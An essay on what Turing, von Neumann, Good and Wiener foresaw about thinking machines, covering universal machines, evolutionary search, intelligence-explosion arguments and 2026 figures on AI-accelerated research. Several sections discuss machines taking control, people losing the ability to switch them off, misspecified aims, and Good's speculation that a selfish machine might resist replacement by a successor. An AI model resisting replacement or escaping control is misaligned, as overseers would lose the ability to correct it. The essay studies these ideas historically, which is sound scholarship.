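# What Turing and von Neumann foresaw about machine intelligence, and evolution as a way to produce it

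## The first computers and the people who thought about their future

Alan Turing and John von Neumann were mathematicians whose work in the 1930s and 1940s helped create the electronic computer. In reports, lectures, articles and radio talks, mostly from 1946 to 1958, they also discussed the future of computers, including machines that learn, machines that build other machines more complex than themselves, and the possibility that people might lose control. Turing compared the search for an intelligent program to biological evolution, and von Neumann asked what a machine would need before its descendants could grow more complex, as the descendants of simple organisms have.

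The people who first thought about the future of computers had little hardware to base their ideas on. In June 1951 Maurice Wilkes, who designed the computer at Cambridge University, told BBC listeners that they could count the world's working electronic digital machines on the fingers of one hand. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) reports that in its early days his own machine usually ran for only minutes between breakdowns.

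Turing (1912–1954) studied at Cambridge, broke German naval ciphers at Bletchley Park during the war, designed a computer for the National Physical Laboratory in London and moved to Manchester University in 1948. Von Neumann (1903–1957), born in Budapest, worked at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and advised several American computer projects. I. J. Good (1916–2009), a statistician, was Turing's assistant at Bletchley Park and later wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses every person in all intellectual activities. Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Nils Aall Barricelli (1912–1993), a Norwegian-Italian mathematician with an interest in genetics, ran some of the first experiments on evolution inside a computer, using the machine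 von Neumann's group had built at Princeton.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1936 | Turing describes a universal machine in a paper on mathematical logic |
| 1945 | Von Neumann drafts the design of a computer that keeps its program in its memory |
| 1946 | Britain announces a computer project, and newspapers write of an "electronic brain" |
| 1947 | Turing tells the London Mathematical Society that he wants a machine that learns from experience |
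| 1948 | A small test computer runs at Manchester; Turing writes his report on intelligent machinery; Wiener publishes *Cybernetics*; von Neumann lectures on a general theory of automata |
| 1950 | Turing proposes the imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by typed answers |
| 1951 | Turing defends the idea of thinking machines on BBC radio |
| 1953 | Barricelli begins his experiments at Princeton |
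| 1954 | Turing dies, aged 41 |
| 1955 | Von Neumann publishes an essay on whether humanity can survive technology |
| 1957 | Von Neumann dies, aged 53; his unfinished lectures on the computer and the brain appear the next year |
| 1965 | Good publishes his essay on the first ultraintelligent machine |
| 1966 | Arthur Burks, a former colleague, publishes von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing automata |

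### The universal machine and the stored program

A universal machine can do the work of any other computing machine once it has a description of that machine. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, arrived at the idea while working on a question in logic, whether a mechanical method could determine for every mathematical statement if it has a proof. He showed that no such method exists. To do so, he first had to define a mechanical method exactly, which he did by imagining a very simple machine.

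The machine has a paper tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. It scans one square at a time and is always in one of a limited number of conditions. The condition and the scanned symbol together determine whether it prints or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which condition it enters next. A table of such rules defines the machine completely. One of Turing's examples prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, on every second square. It needs four rules, and Turing showed how to write each as a string of digits.

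| Condition | What the machine does on a blank square | Next condition | The rule in digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prints 0, moves right | 2 | 3133253117 |
| 2 | Moves right | 3 | 31133531117 |
| 3 | Prints 1, moves right | 4 | 311133225311117 |
| 4 | Moves right | 1 | 31111335317 |

In the first rule, 31 stands for condition 1, 3 for the blank square, 32 for the printed 0, 5 for the move to the right, 311 for condition 2 and 7 for the end of the rule. Joining the four strings in order gives a single 47-digit number that represents the whole machine.

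A description of a machine is therefore a series of symbols that can be written on a tape. Turing worked out the rules for a universal machine, which reads such a description, finds the rule that applies, carries it out and then looks for the next one. It prints whatever the described machine would have printed.

This device existed only on paper. When Turing explained it, his friend David Champernowne replied that a real one would need the Albert Hall, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*. Wartime electronics removed that obstacle, but the first electronic computers were slow to change from one job to another. Operators of ENIAC, built at the University of Pennsylvania between 1943 and 1945, had to set switches and plug in cables for each new task.

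The remedy was the stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data and in the same form, as numbers. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave the example 6809430217. This number can be stored as data, but when used as an instruction it makes the machine add the number in position 6809 of the memory to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in 4302. The final 17 is the code for that operation. Loading different numbers therefore gives the computer a different job without rewiring. A program can also change its own instructions as it runs by doing arithmetic on them. Other instructions make the machine jump back and repeat part of the program until some condition holds, so a short program can direct a very long calculation.

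Von Neumann's 1945 draft set out this design for a computer named EDVAC. Historians disagree about what the design owed to Turing. Some, such as Martin Davis, hold that von Neumann took the basic insight from Turing's logic. Thomas Haigh and Mark Priestley, in a column for Communications of the ACM, present the typescript of a 1945 lecture in which von Neumann explained Turing's universal machine and called it "simple and neat". But he never mentioned the machine in his design papers of those years or in his letters seeking support for such computers. Haigh and Priestley conclude that he valued it as a model of what machines can calculate but did not base his design on it. Their reading seems better supported, since von Neumann clearly understood the idea and had every reason to use it if it helped.

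The stored-program computer is a universal machine in practice, within the limits of its memory. Turing pointed out in 1950 that, apart from questions of speed, people can therefore write a new program for each new computing task instead of designing a new machine. Someone who wants a machine with a new ability has to find the right instructions for a machine that already exists.

### Turing's argument of 1951

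On 15 May 1951 Turing applied this to the brain in a BBC talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*. His argument runs as follows.

1. A digital computer can replace any machine that takes in data and later prints out results. It cannot replace a bulldozer, but it can replace any rival calculating machine.
2. To make it do so, a programmer has it calculate what the other machine would do in given circumstances and print the same answers.
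3. So if any machine deserves the name of brain, a computer with a program that imitates that machine deserves it too.
4. Suppose that real brains, including human ones, are a sort of machine.
5. Then a digital computer with a suitable program will behave like a brain.

Turing granted that people could reasonably challenge the assumptions behind this. The computer needs enough storage and speed to carry out the calculation. He thought existing machines might well be fast enough but probably had far too little storage. Both are engineering problems. The remaining, more fundamental assumption is that calculation can in principle predict what a brain will do. The physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics rules out any such prediction, because events at the smallest scale are partly a matter of chance.

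Turing did not answer Eddington on the air, but he did in a letter of about June 1951 to the computer scientist Beatrice Worsley, which Gonçalves (2024) prints in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*. Turing wrote that if neurons follow laws of chance, a computer can "calculate random samples" of what a mechanism made of them would do. It need not predict what a particular brain will do next. He had used the same argument in 1950 against the objection that the nervous system works by continuous quantities and a computer by separate steps. A differential analyser, which is a continuous calculating machine, gives slightly inexact answers. A digital computer asked for the value of π could pass for one by choosing at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with 3.14 the most likely.

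This answers the objection about chance, since the argument only requires a computer that behaves as some brain might. But brains might still do something no computer can calculate even approximately. The mathematician Roger Penrose has argued since 1989 that they do, because people can see the truth of statements that a given formal system cannot prove. Turing had already answered this kind of argument in 1947, saying that mathematicians make mistakes too, so nobody should demand that a machine be infallible.

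The conclusion is also only about behaviour. The Manchester neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that he would not equate machine with brain until a machine wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and the five steps would not have persuaded him. Turing knew this, and remarked in the talk that "to think" was a shorter and less accurate way of saying "to imitate a brain".

Even if every step of Turing's argument is correct, it establishes only that there is a program that would make a computer behave like a brain. Turing agreed entirely with critics who said that nobody yet knew how to write one. He compared the programmer to a man on a desert island who has to write a treatise on family life on Mars, but is short of paper and would not know what to write even if he had enough.

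### Lady Lovelace's objection

Most scientists of the time objected to more than that, regarding the computer as a very fast calculator and the talk of "electronic brains" as a newspaper stunt. Jones (2016), in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, found that BBC speakers repeatedly assured listeners that computers do not think for themselves. A columnist in The Spectator (1949) also reminded readers that the new Cambridge machine "is not a mechanical brain".

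Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge physicist and computing pioneer, made the case most persistently. In November 1946 he wrote to *The Times* that the machines could do only what their operators instructed them to do. Three years later he found support in the notes that Ada Lovelace published in 1843 on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. Lovelace wanted to guard against "exaggerated ideas" of the engine's powers, in a passage that *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything. It can do whatever we know ..."

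In his 1949 book, Hartree left open whether engineers could build equipment that learns. He called this a "stimulating and exciting question" and said only that the machines of the day did not seem to have that ability. In his radio talk of May 1951, he made Lovelace's remark slightly stronger by adding the word "only", so that the machine could do only those things that people know how to command.

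Turing's reply, ten days later, focused on that word. He agreed that a machine does what its program orders, since anything else would be a mechanical fault. But people can give an order without knowing what will come of it, just as a gardener can grow a plant without understanding germination. If a program did something interesting that its author had not anticipated, Turing was inclined to say that the machine had originated something. He thought the objection rested on a mistake to which mathematicians and philosophers were especially prone, the belief that whoever grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once. Max Newman, the Manchester mathematician who had spoken a week before him in the same series, similarly said that it is not hard to write a program of moderate length whose course even its author cannot predict.

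Turing and Newman were right that computers can surprise their programmers, as every programmer who has hunted for an error knows. Whether surprise amounts to originality is harder to say. Turing expected critics to answer that the creative act lay in the surprised person and that the machine deserved no credit. He had given a better reply in 1947, which Gonçalves quotes in *Can machines think?*. Turing said that people had so far given computers only jobs that they had thought out in detail. He asked whether computers always had to be used that way, and proposed machines that learn.

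"Unlimited impact" is a later summary of what the pioneers expected from computers. Turing's closest words to this come at the end of the 1951 talk, after a few sentences on the unpleasant prospect of machines more intelligent than people. He said that speakers on the subject usually offer some comfort by naming a human characteristic that no machine could ever imitate, such as writing good English. He could offer no such comfort, "for I believe that no such bounds can be set." His claim was about which human traits a machine could imitate, not how that would affect society. Hartree had come closer to the later phrase in 1946, when he told a reporter that the implications of the new machine were "so vast that we cannot conceive how they will affect our civilisation", though he meant the uses of fast calculation.

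### Search, evolution and language models

If a suitable program exists but nobody knows how to write it, one can try to search for it by generating candidates and testing them until one is good enough. Testing every candidate is infeasible, because the memory of the Manchester computer alone could hold about 10^50,000 different patterns of digits. A practical method has to use the results so far to choose what to try next.

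Evolution by natural selection does this without anyone directing it or understanding why a change helps. It needs only three conditions. Individuals must vary, partly because of mutations, which are changes to the hereditary material. Offspring must inherit much of what made their parents different. Some variants must leave more offspring than others. Where all three hold, the successful variants become more common, later mutations add to them, and complex organs can build up from small changes over many generations.

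An evolutionary search copies the procedure. A computer holds a population of candidate designs, gives each a score, called its fitness, and replaces the poor ones with altered copies of the better ones. Then it repeats the cycle. The method relies on small changes to good designs sometimes producing better ones. When almost every change to a working program breaks it, the search has few working variants to select from.

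Language models, the basis of most current AI systems, are the programs that now come closest to what Turing described. A language model takes in text and calculates how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next. To write, it picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and calculates again. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, which start out random. During training, a computer goes through an enormous amount of text and gradually changes the numbers to give a higher probability to the words that actually came next. Engineers write the training procedure, but nobody sets the numbers by hand, and nobody can tell from the procedure what the finished model will be able to do.

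## Turing and Good on machines that overtake people

A program that does what a brain does might later do it better. Writers on this prospect often conflate three claims: that machines may surpass people in intelligence, that they may take control, and that their progress may accelerate itself because machines design better machines. A machine could be more intelligent than everyone without having power over anyone, and machines could take control even if human designers improved them only slowly. Turing wrote about surpassing and control between 1948 and 1951. I. J. Good introduced the idea of self-accelerating progress at the end of the 1950s. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of the subject, lists Turing's claim under 1951 and Good's under 1959.

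### Rivals in intellectual power

In his 1948 report on intelligent machinery, Turing listed the reasons people gave for rejecting the idea. The first was an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have any rivals in intellectual power. He thought intellectuals felt this as much as anyone and had more to lose. He compared the prospect to another animal species superseding us, which nobody could rule out in theory. He regarded the objection as purely emotional and saw no need to refute it. In 1950 he named it the "Heads in the Sand" objection and remarked that people who felt it needed consolation more than argument.

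He returned to the animals in his BBC talk of 15 May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*. He said that the pig or the rat might one day supersede us, but that we have lived with both for so long without their growing much cleverer that we no longer worry about it. We expect it to take several million years, if it happens at all. Turing thought the danger from machines was much closer. If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, which he called "remote but not astronomically remote". The thousand years was an outer limit, and he gave no probability that machines would supersede us.

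Turing also offered little evidence that machines would pass the human level as well as reach it. The best support in his writings is a 1950 remark that the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, though he used the figure only as a margin of safety for imitating a brain. If a computer can imitate a brain at all, a sufficiently fast one can do a year of the same thinking in a day, which is a kind of superiority that requires no new discovery about intelligence.

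### From greater ability to control

Turing went further in another talk from about the same time, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951). He gave it on The '51 Society, a BBC discussion programme from Manchester whose regular panel included Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. He asked listeners to assume that intelligent machines were possible and to consider the consequences. He expected intellectuals to oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs. He thought they would probably be mistaken, since there would be plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. Once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel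 Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

Both of Turing's reasons concern ability. When a mathematician dies, most of their skill is lost and a student has to start again, whereas a machine can keep what it has learned and pass it to others. This explains how machines might overtake people, but not why they would then rule. Turing did not say what the machines would want, or how they would get hold of factories, money or armies. Very clever people do not usually govern the less clever, so his "therefore" depends on a premise that he left out.

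Butler had been predicting since the 1860s that machines would out-evolve people and rule them, according to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller finds a country whose people destroyed their more advanced machinery after reading a treatise on this danger. Its author observes that machines have improved far faster than any animal, and that people already spend their lives stoking, repairing and building them. In this account, people keep the better machines because they are useful and eventually cannot live without them, so the machines gain control without wanting it. Another Erewhonian writer replies that machines are only extra limbs of the human body, so their progress is human progress.

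Dependence on machines could also weaken the safeguard that Turing mentioned on 15 May. He said people might keep the machines in a subservient position, "for instance by turning off the power ...", though even then we should feel "greatly humbled" as a species. Switching off works only if people notice the trouble in time and can do without the machine. Butler's Erewhonians destroyed nearly three centuries of inventions while they still could.

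In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues offer a more recent way to fill the gap. They argue that the danger comes from competition for scarce resources, not from malice. A machine can use energy, materials and computing power for almost any goal, and people need much of the same. This is a reason to expect conflict, but it assumes that the machine pursues goals in the world at large and has the means to win, so it would not apply to a program that only answers questions, however intelligent.

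### Irony with a serious point

Some scholars have not taken Turing's remarks about control very seriously. Jack Copeland, who edited his papers, dismissed them in 2004 as "comic-strip stuff". Diane Proudfoot read them as gentle mockery, with a serious edge, of people who panic about machines. Bernardo Gonçalves sees the irony as aimed at intellectuals who would sacrifice independent thought to keep their power. In his reading, Turing sincerely believed in the machines and looked forward to them because they would turn privileged intellectual work into mechanical work and so help distribute power.

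The texts support Gonçalves on the target of Turing's joke. In his 1947 lecture, Turing predicted that the "masters" who program computers might resist automation of their own work by surrounding it with mystery and "well chosen gibberish". He wrote of intellectuals with more to lose in 1948, and of intellectuals afraid for their jobs in 1951. He probably meant something by the joke, since he repeated it over five years.

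The hope that machines would distribute power is more of a reconstruction, since Turing never set out such a programme. He also said on 15 May that the whole species would feel humbled, which includes people with no privileges to lose. Even if he was partly joking, he didn't need to compare the time scale of the danger with that of animal evolution, or say that it "can give us anxiety", just to tease professors. He seems to have been amused by the people who would be upset, but serious about the possibility that machines would overtake us.

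### Minds above the critical size

Turing came closest to the idea of self-feeding progress in his 1950 paper, where he compared minds to atomic piles, as people then called nuclear reactors. When a neutron enters a pile from outside, it splits atoms, which release more neutrons. This disturbance dies away in a pile below the critical size, but in a larger one it can grow until the pile is destroyed. Turing suggested that most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. He thought a smallish proportion are supercritical, so that one idea may lead them to a whole theory of further ideas. Animal minds seemed to him very definitely subcritical. He then asked whether a machine could be made supercritical.

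He gave no formula, but the usual one for chain reactions shows the difference. In it, *k* is the average number of new ideas that each idea prompts. If *k* is below 1, a single idea from outside leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*) ideas in all, which is two when *k* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If *k* is above 1, the sum has no limit. With *k* at 1.1, the fiftieth round of replies alone adds about 117 ideas. A small change in a mind near the threshold can therefore greatly change how many ideas it produces.

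Turing offered this comparison as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief", not as a proof. He used it to answer Lady Lovelace, since a supercritical machine would give back much more than its programmer had put in. The comparison does not yet describe an intelligence explosion, because a supercritical mind can produce more and more ideas without becoming any cleverer. Its ability grows only if some of those ideas improve the mind itself.

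### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good took that step in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, supposed that engineers had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million. They could then use it to design a better one. At this point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur", and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. (Von Neumann had earlier used the word "explosive" for automata that build more complex automata, but this concerned construction, not intelligence.) Good also thought that a mechanical brain would be of little use until it neared a critical size, and that the world would then pass quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. He wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because it would lengthen the transition and give people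 time to adapt.

In 1962 Good described the route in more detail in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, but "the baby Newton" would cost only a small percentage more than that. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. By an "explosive" development he meant one far faster than in any science before.

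Good published the best-known version in a 1965 essay. The essay grew out of talks he had given in 1962 and 1963, according to the acknowledgements reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Its central argument has five steps.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. The design of machines is one of these activities.
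3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Step 1 is a definition and step 2 is a plain fact. Step 3 is less certain. It reasons that if people managed to design the machine, and it is a better designer than people, it should be able to improve on their work. But the definition compares the machine with any single person, and large organisations design advanced machines. A machine that surpassed each engineer in a company might still fall short of the company. However, a factory that can build one such machine can also build a thousand, and Good pointed out in his 1962 essay that machines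 could exchange information much faster than human committees and in effect act as one.

In 1962 Good wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a better successor, and he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. In a note to the same essay, he added that brains above a certain size might run into insuperable problems of organisation, as businesses and countries can. He thought this unlikely, and regarded it as "odds on" that no ceiling would confine machine intelligence to uninspired work.

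Good's predicted dates slipped over time. In 1958 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which implies a date between 1972 and 1988. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century. The novelist Vernor Vinge quoted that forecast in 1993 in *Technological Singularity*, whose title uses a word von Neumann had applied to accelerating technology. By 1970, in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good wrote of "a few decades". The century ended without such a machine, and no AI system of late 2026 far surpasses every person at everything. Good was more accurate about the machine's form. He expected the first one to incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry", as he put it in the abstract of his 1965 essay, *Speculations Concerning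 the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and that describes today's leading systems well.

### The purpose put into the machine

Good's essay opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, and the docility condition takes up half a sentence. Meeting that condition would already mean solving most of the control problem, because the machine would have to tell people truthfully how to control it. If it did not, its advice would be worthless, and they might have no other way to find out. Good had been more direct in 1958, when he said that the outcome could be Utopia or "the extermination of the human race" and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. By 1970 he was proposing an association to deal with the dangers.

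In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), a lecture he gave to American scientists in December 1959 and published in *Science* the following May, Norbert Wiener explained why giving a machine the right aim might be hard. A machine may work so fast that it finishes its task long before anyone understands how it is going about it, so people "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". They therefore need to check beforehand that the aim they give it is what they truly want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

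Wiener's examples do not require an ultraintelligent machine. A bottle factory with a program for maximum output can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learns to fight a nuclear war has to learn from war games, because people would not survive enough real nuclear wars to train it. If the rules of the game do not match what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener also made a comparison with slavery. Masters want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He thought that as machines became more capable, they came closer to dominating people as Butler had foreseen.

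Wiener's main evidence was a program that played checkers. It adjusted the weights it gave to features of a position according to which games it had won, and after 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat the person who had written it. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known program of this kind, answered in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions derived from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

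Wiener's warning does not require a machine to have a will, though Samuel was right that his own program had none. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner ordered, and he goes bankrupt because he ordered the wrong thing. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" describe how the trouble would arise, since a machine told to win will derive smaller goals that nobody examined. His reply also applies less well to language models. A programmer in 1960 specified the rules by which the machine learned and the features it could consider, but the developers of a language model do not specify most of the features it learns to use, so they cannot infer its intentions from their instructions alone.

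Neither man changed his position. Wiener later told an interviewer for U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* that there was definitely a danger of machines getting the upper hand, and that the danger was essentially human "intellectual laziness". In draft comments for an editor of Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession" and judged the fears largely unjustified. He conceded in another draft that Wiener would have been far more worried if he had foreseen how quickly computers would improve.

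### From better machines to an explosion

Good's fourth step is the weakest part of his argument. Even if each machine can design a better one, progress may not speed up, because the next improvement may be harder to find. Suppose a machine needs two years to design a successor twice as able as itself, and a designer twice as able does the same work in half the time. Whether progress speeds up then depends on how much more work each doubling takes than the one before.

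| Work needed for each new doubling | Years that successive doublings take | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The same as for the last | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 … | Ability grows without limit within 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 … | Ability grows without limit within 8 years |
| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | Steady growth, 32-fold in 10 years |
| Three times as much | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 … | Growth slows, 8-fold in 9.5 years |

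Some physical limit would interrupt the growth in the top two rows, but by then the machines might be far more capable than people. In the bottom row, machines design better machines forever without an explosion. Good's premises are consistent with every row, so he needed a further premise, that difficulty rises more slowly than ability. He gave no evidence for it in this argument.

The calculation also assumes that a cleverer designer works faster, but design requires experiments as well as thought. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes time on expensive computers. If a quarter of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, a machine that thinks a hundred times faster would finish the project only about 3.9 times as fast, and even infinitely fast thought would make it only four times as fast. In a note to Good's 1962 essay, an editor raised a similar doubt,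 that some scientific problems might delay even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time.

The reply is that a better researcher needs fewer experiments, and there is some evidence for this. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) had the model Claude Opus 5.5 choose the experiments on eight AI research tasks while a fixed program ran them. The model used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempts by 24 human experts. Such gains allow more research on a fixed supply of computers, but each further gain still has to be found, and the table applies to these gains too.

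### AI research done by AI in 2026

For decades nobody could measure any of this, because machines contributed little to their own design beyond calculation. Now language models write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and some research systems let a model rewrite the program that directs an AI agent.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.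 In a securities filing that month, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

OpenAI instead counted tasks in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). It estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely by type of task. It was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% for those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

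So machines already speed up the design of better machines, as Good said they would, and they started well before becoming ultraintelligent. This start is more gradual than Good expected in 1958, when he thought mechanical brains would be nearly useless until just before the explosion. We can't yet tell from the figures which row of the table applies. One doubling of the pace fits the top rows, where each step takes less time than the last, but it would also fit a single gain from automating the easier work, after which the harder tasks limit the pace.

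Forecasters accordingly disagree about when AI will overtake human experts. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He had earlier thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, and changed his mind largely because AI advanced so fast in mathematics. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, since a computer can check a proof without waiting for an experiment. In a debate that Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Another doubling of the pace at the AI companies, without a matching increase in computers, would be strong evidence for Patel's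 view.

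## Von Neumann on technology that outruns politics

Von Neumann also expected progress to accelerate, but the danger he described in public did not depend on intelligent machines. In *Can we survive technology?*, published in the business magazine Fortune, von Neumann (1955) argued that technology as a whole had outgrown the planet and the countries that divided it. He had direct experience with the most dangerous part of that technology. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), a friend of 25 years, wrote in the memoir *John von Neumann 1903-1957* that von Neumann had joined the US Atomic Energy Commission and chaired a committee on intercontinental missiles.

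### Running out of room

The Industrial Revolution gave people cheaper energy, easier control over processes and faster communications, and each made the other two more effective. Von Neumann observed that people mostly used the extra speed to work on a larger scale in the same time, rather than to finish the same work sooner, because human reaction times and habits set the pace of most activities.

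Suppose a government can manage the area its messages and troops can reach in a day. If they travel 200 kilometres a day, that area is about 125,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of England. If they travel ten times as fast, the area is a hundred times as large, and at 20,000 kilometres a day it covers the whole Earth.

For about 150 years, industry had new territory to spread into as it grew, and countries joined into larger political units. This relieved the tensions that new technology created, and von Neumann called it a "safety factor". It stops working once operations reach the size of the Earth, because further acceleration then exposes countries to each other's actions without giving any of them more room. He concluded that the crisis came from technology's relation to geography and politics, and would have come even without any accident or human error.

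The effect appeared first in war, where by 1940 even the larger countries of continental western Europe were too small as military units. Von Neumann expected that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900. He saw little chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would simply hold each other in check, though he declined to say whether war would come before 1980.

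It did not, and the two never fought each other directly. Countries have not merged into larger units either. The United Nations had 60 members when the essay appeared and has 193 now. Von Neumann seems to have underestimated how far the threat of retaliation could protect even a medium-sized country, since Britain and France can strike back from submarines that an attacker cannot find. But seven decades without nuclear war are a single case, which included some narrow escapes, and cannot show that the risk was small. Ulam recalled that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War had been amazingly correct, but that he then thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost at once. Ulam suspected that game theory had led him to expect too much rationality in history.

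The premise about human reaction times has also become weaker. Where machines act without waiting for a person, as in automatic share trading, processes do take less time, and a larger country gains no extra time to respond. Von Neumann recognised this in warfare, where he feared that a minor invention could be decisive before anyone devised a defence. His general argument, however, is about a shortage of space, not the shortage of time that Wiener described when he warned about machines that finish before anyone understands them.

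### Bans and small decisions

Von Neumann called banning a dangerous technology a "pseudosolution". He argued that technologies and their underlying sciences are so intertwined that in the long run only stopping all technological progress would work. Officials who tried to keep military science separate from open science succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. That can be long enough to protect a military secret, but it is too short for a ban, which has to last.

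A country that breaks a ban also gains an advantage over those that obey it, so someone would have to enforce the ban worldwide. Any authority able to do that would be a sign that the world had already solved its international problems. Von Neumann thought the most important reason against a ban was that prohibiting invention went against the whole spirit of the industrial age. He thought people would accept a ban only after the disasters they feared had happened.

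Later history supports him only in part. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and secretly expanded its own programme, much as his point about cheating would suggest. But under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries stopped making nearly all the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, without a world government. That agreement did not restrict research, and manufacturers had substitutes, so there was little to gain by cheating. Von Neumann's case is strongest for technologies that bring a military advantage and are easy to hide. He also gave little attention to the possibility of banning a use of a technology while allowing the research to continue.

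Von Neumann would have preferred to abolish war as a means of national policy, but he doubted that fear would be enough to achieve this, because the revulsion after the First World War had not lasted through the next serious crisis. The remaining option was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". Countries would also need new political forms, which he did not try to design because most first guesses about the social effects of technology turn out wrong. He could specify only the human qualities required: "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

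This plan is not very safe if a single mistake can be fatal. If each decision has a 99% chance of being right, 100 independent decisions have only about a 37% chance of all being right. Von Neumann promised only relative safety, and his advice works better when people can notice and correct errors in time.

### His forecasts and what happened

Von Neumann's forecasts mainly covered the years to 1980, with some guesses about the decades after. They have a mixed record when compared with figures for 2024. The energy supply figures below come from the International Energy Agency, the electricity price from the US Energy Information Administration, the robot count from the International Federation of Robotics (an industry body), and the warming estimate from the World Meteorological Organization. The evidence on cloud seeding comes from a review of studies by the US Government Accountability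 Office.

| What von Neumann wrote in 1955 | His date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power will compete with coal and oil in the United States | Soon | Reactors produce about 9% of the world's electricity |
| Energy may be free, like "the unmetered air" | A few decades | American households pay about 16 cents per kilowatt-hour |
| Coal and oil may serve mainly as raw materials for chemicals | A few decades | Fossil fuels supply about 80% of the world's energy |
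| Automatic control will spread through industry, logistics and planning | The next decades | Factories use about 4.7 million robots |
| Carbon dioxide may have warmed the world by about 1°F | Already by 1955 | The world was about 2.8°F (1.55°C) warmer in 2024 than in 1850–1900 |
| People will probably intervene in weather and climate on a vast scale | A few decades | Cloud seeding adds between 0 and 20% to rain or snow, and nobody controls the climate |

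His least accurate prediction was about the price of energy. Most of the cost of nuclear electricity goes into building the plant, so plentiful fuel does not make the power cheap. Nuclear power stations also still boil water to drive turbines, a roundabout method that he expected engineers to abandon and compared to early cars built to look like buggies.

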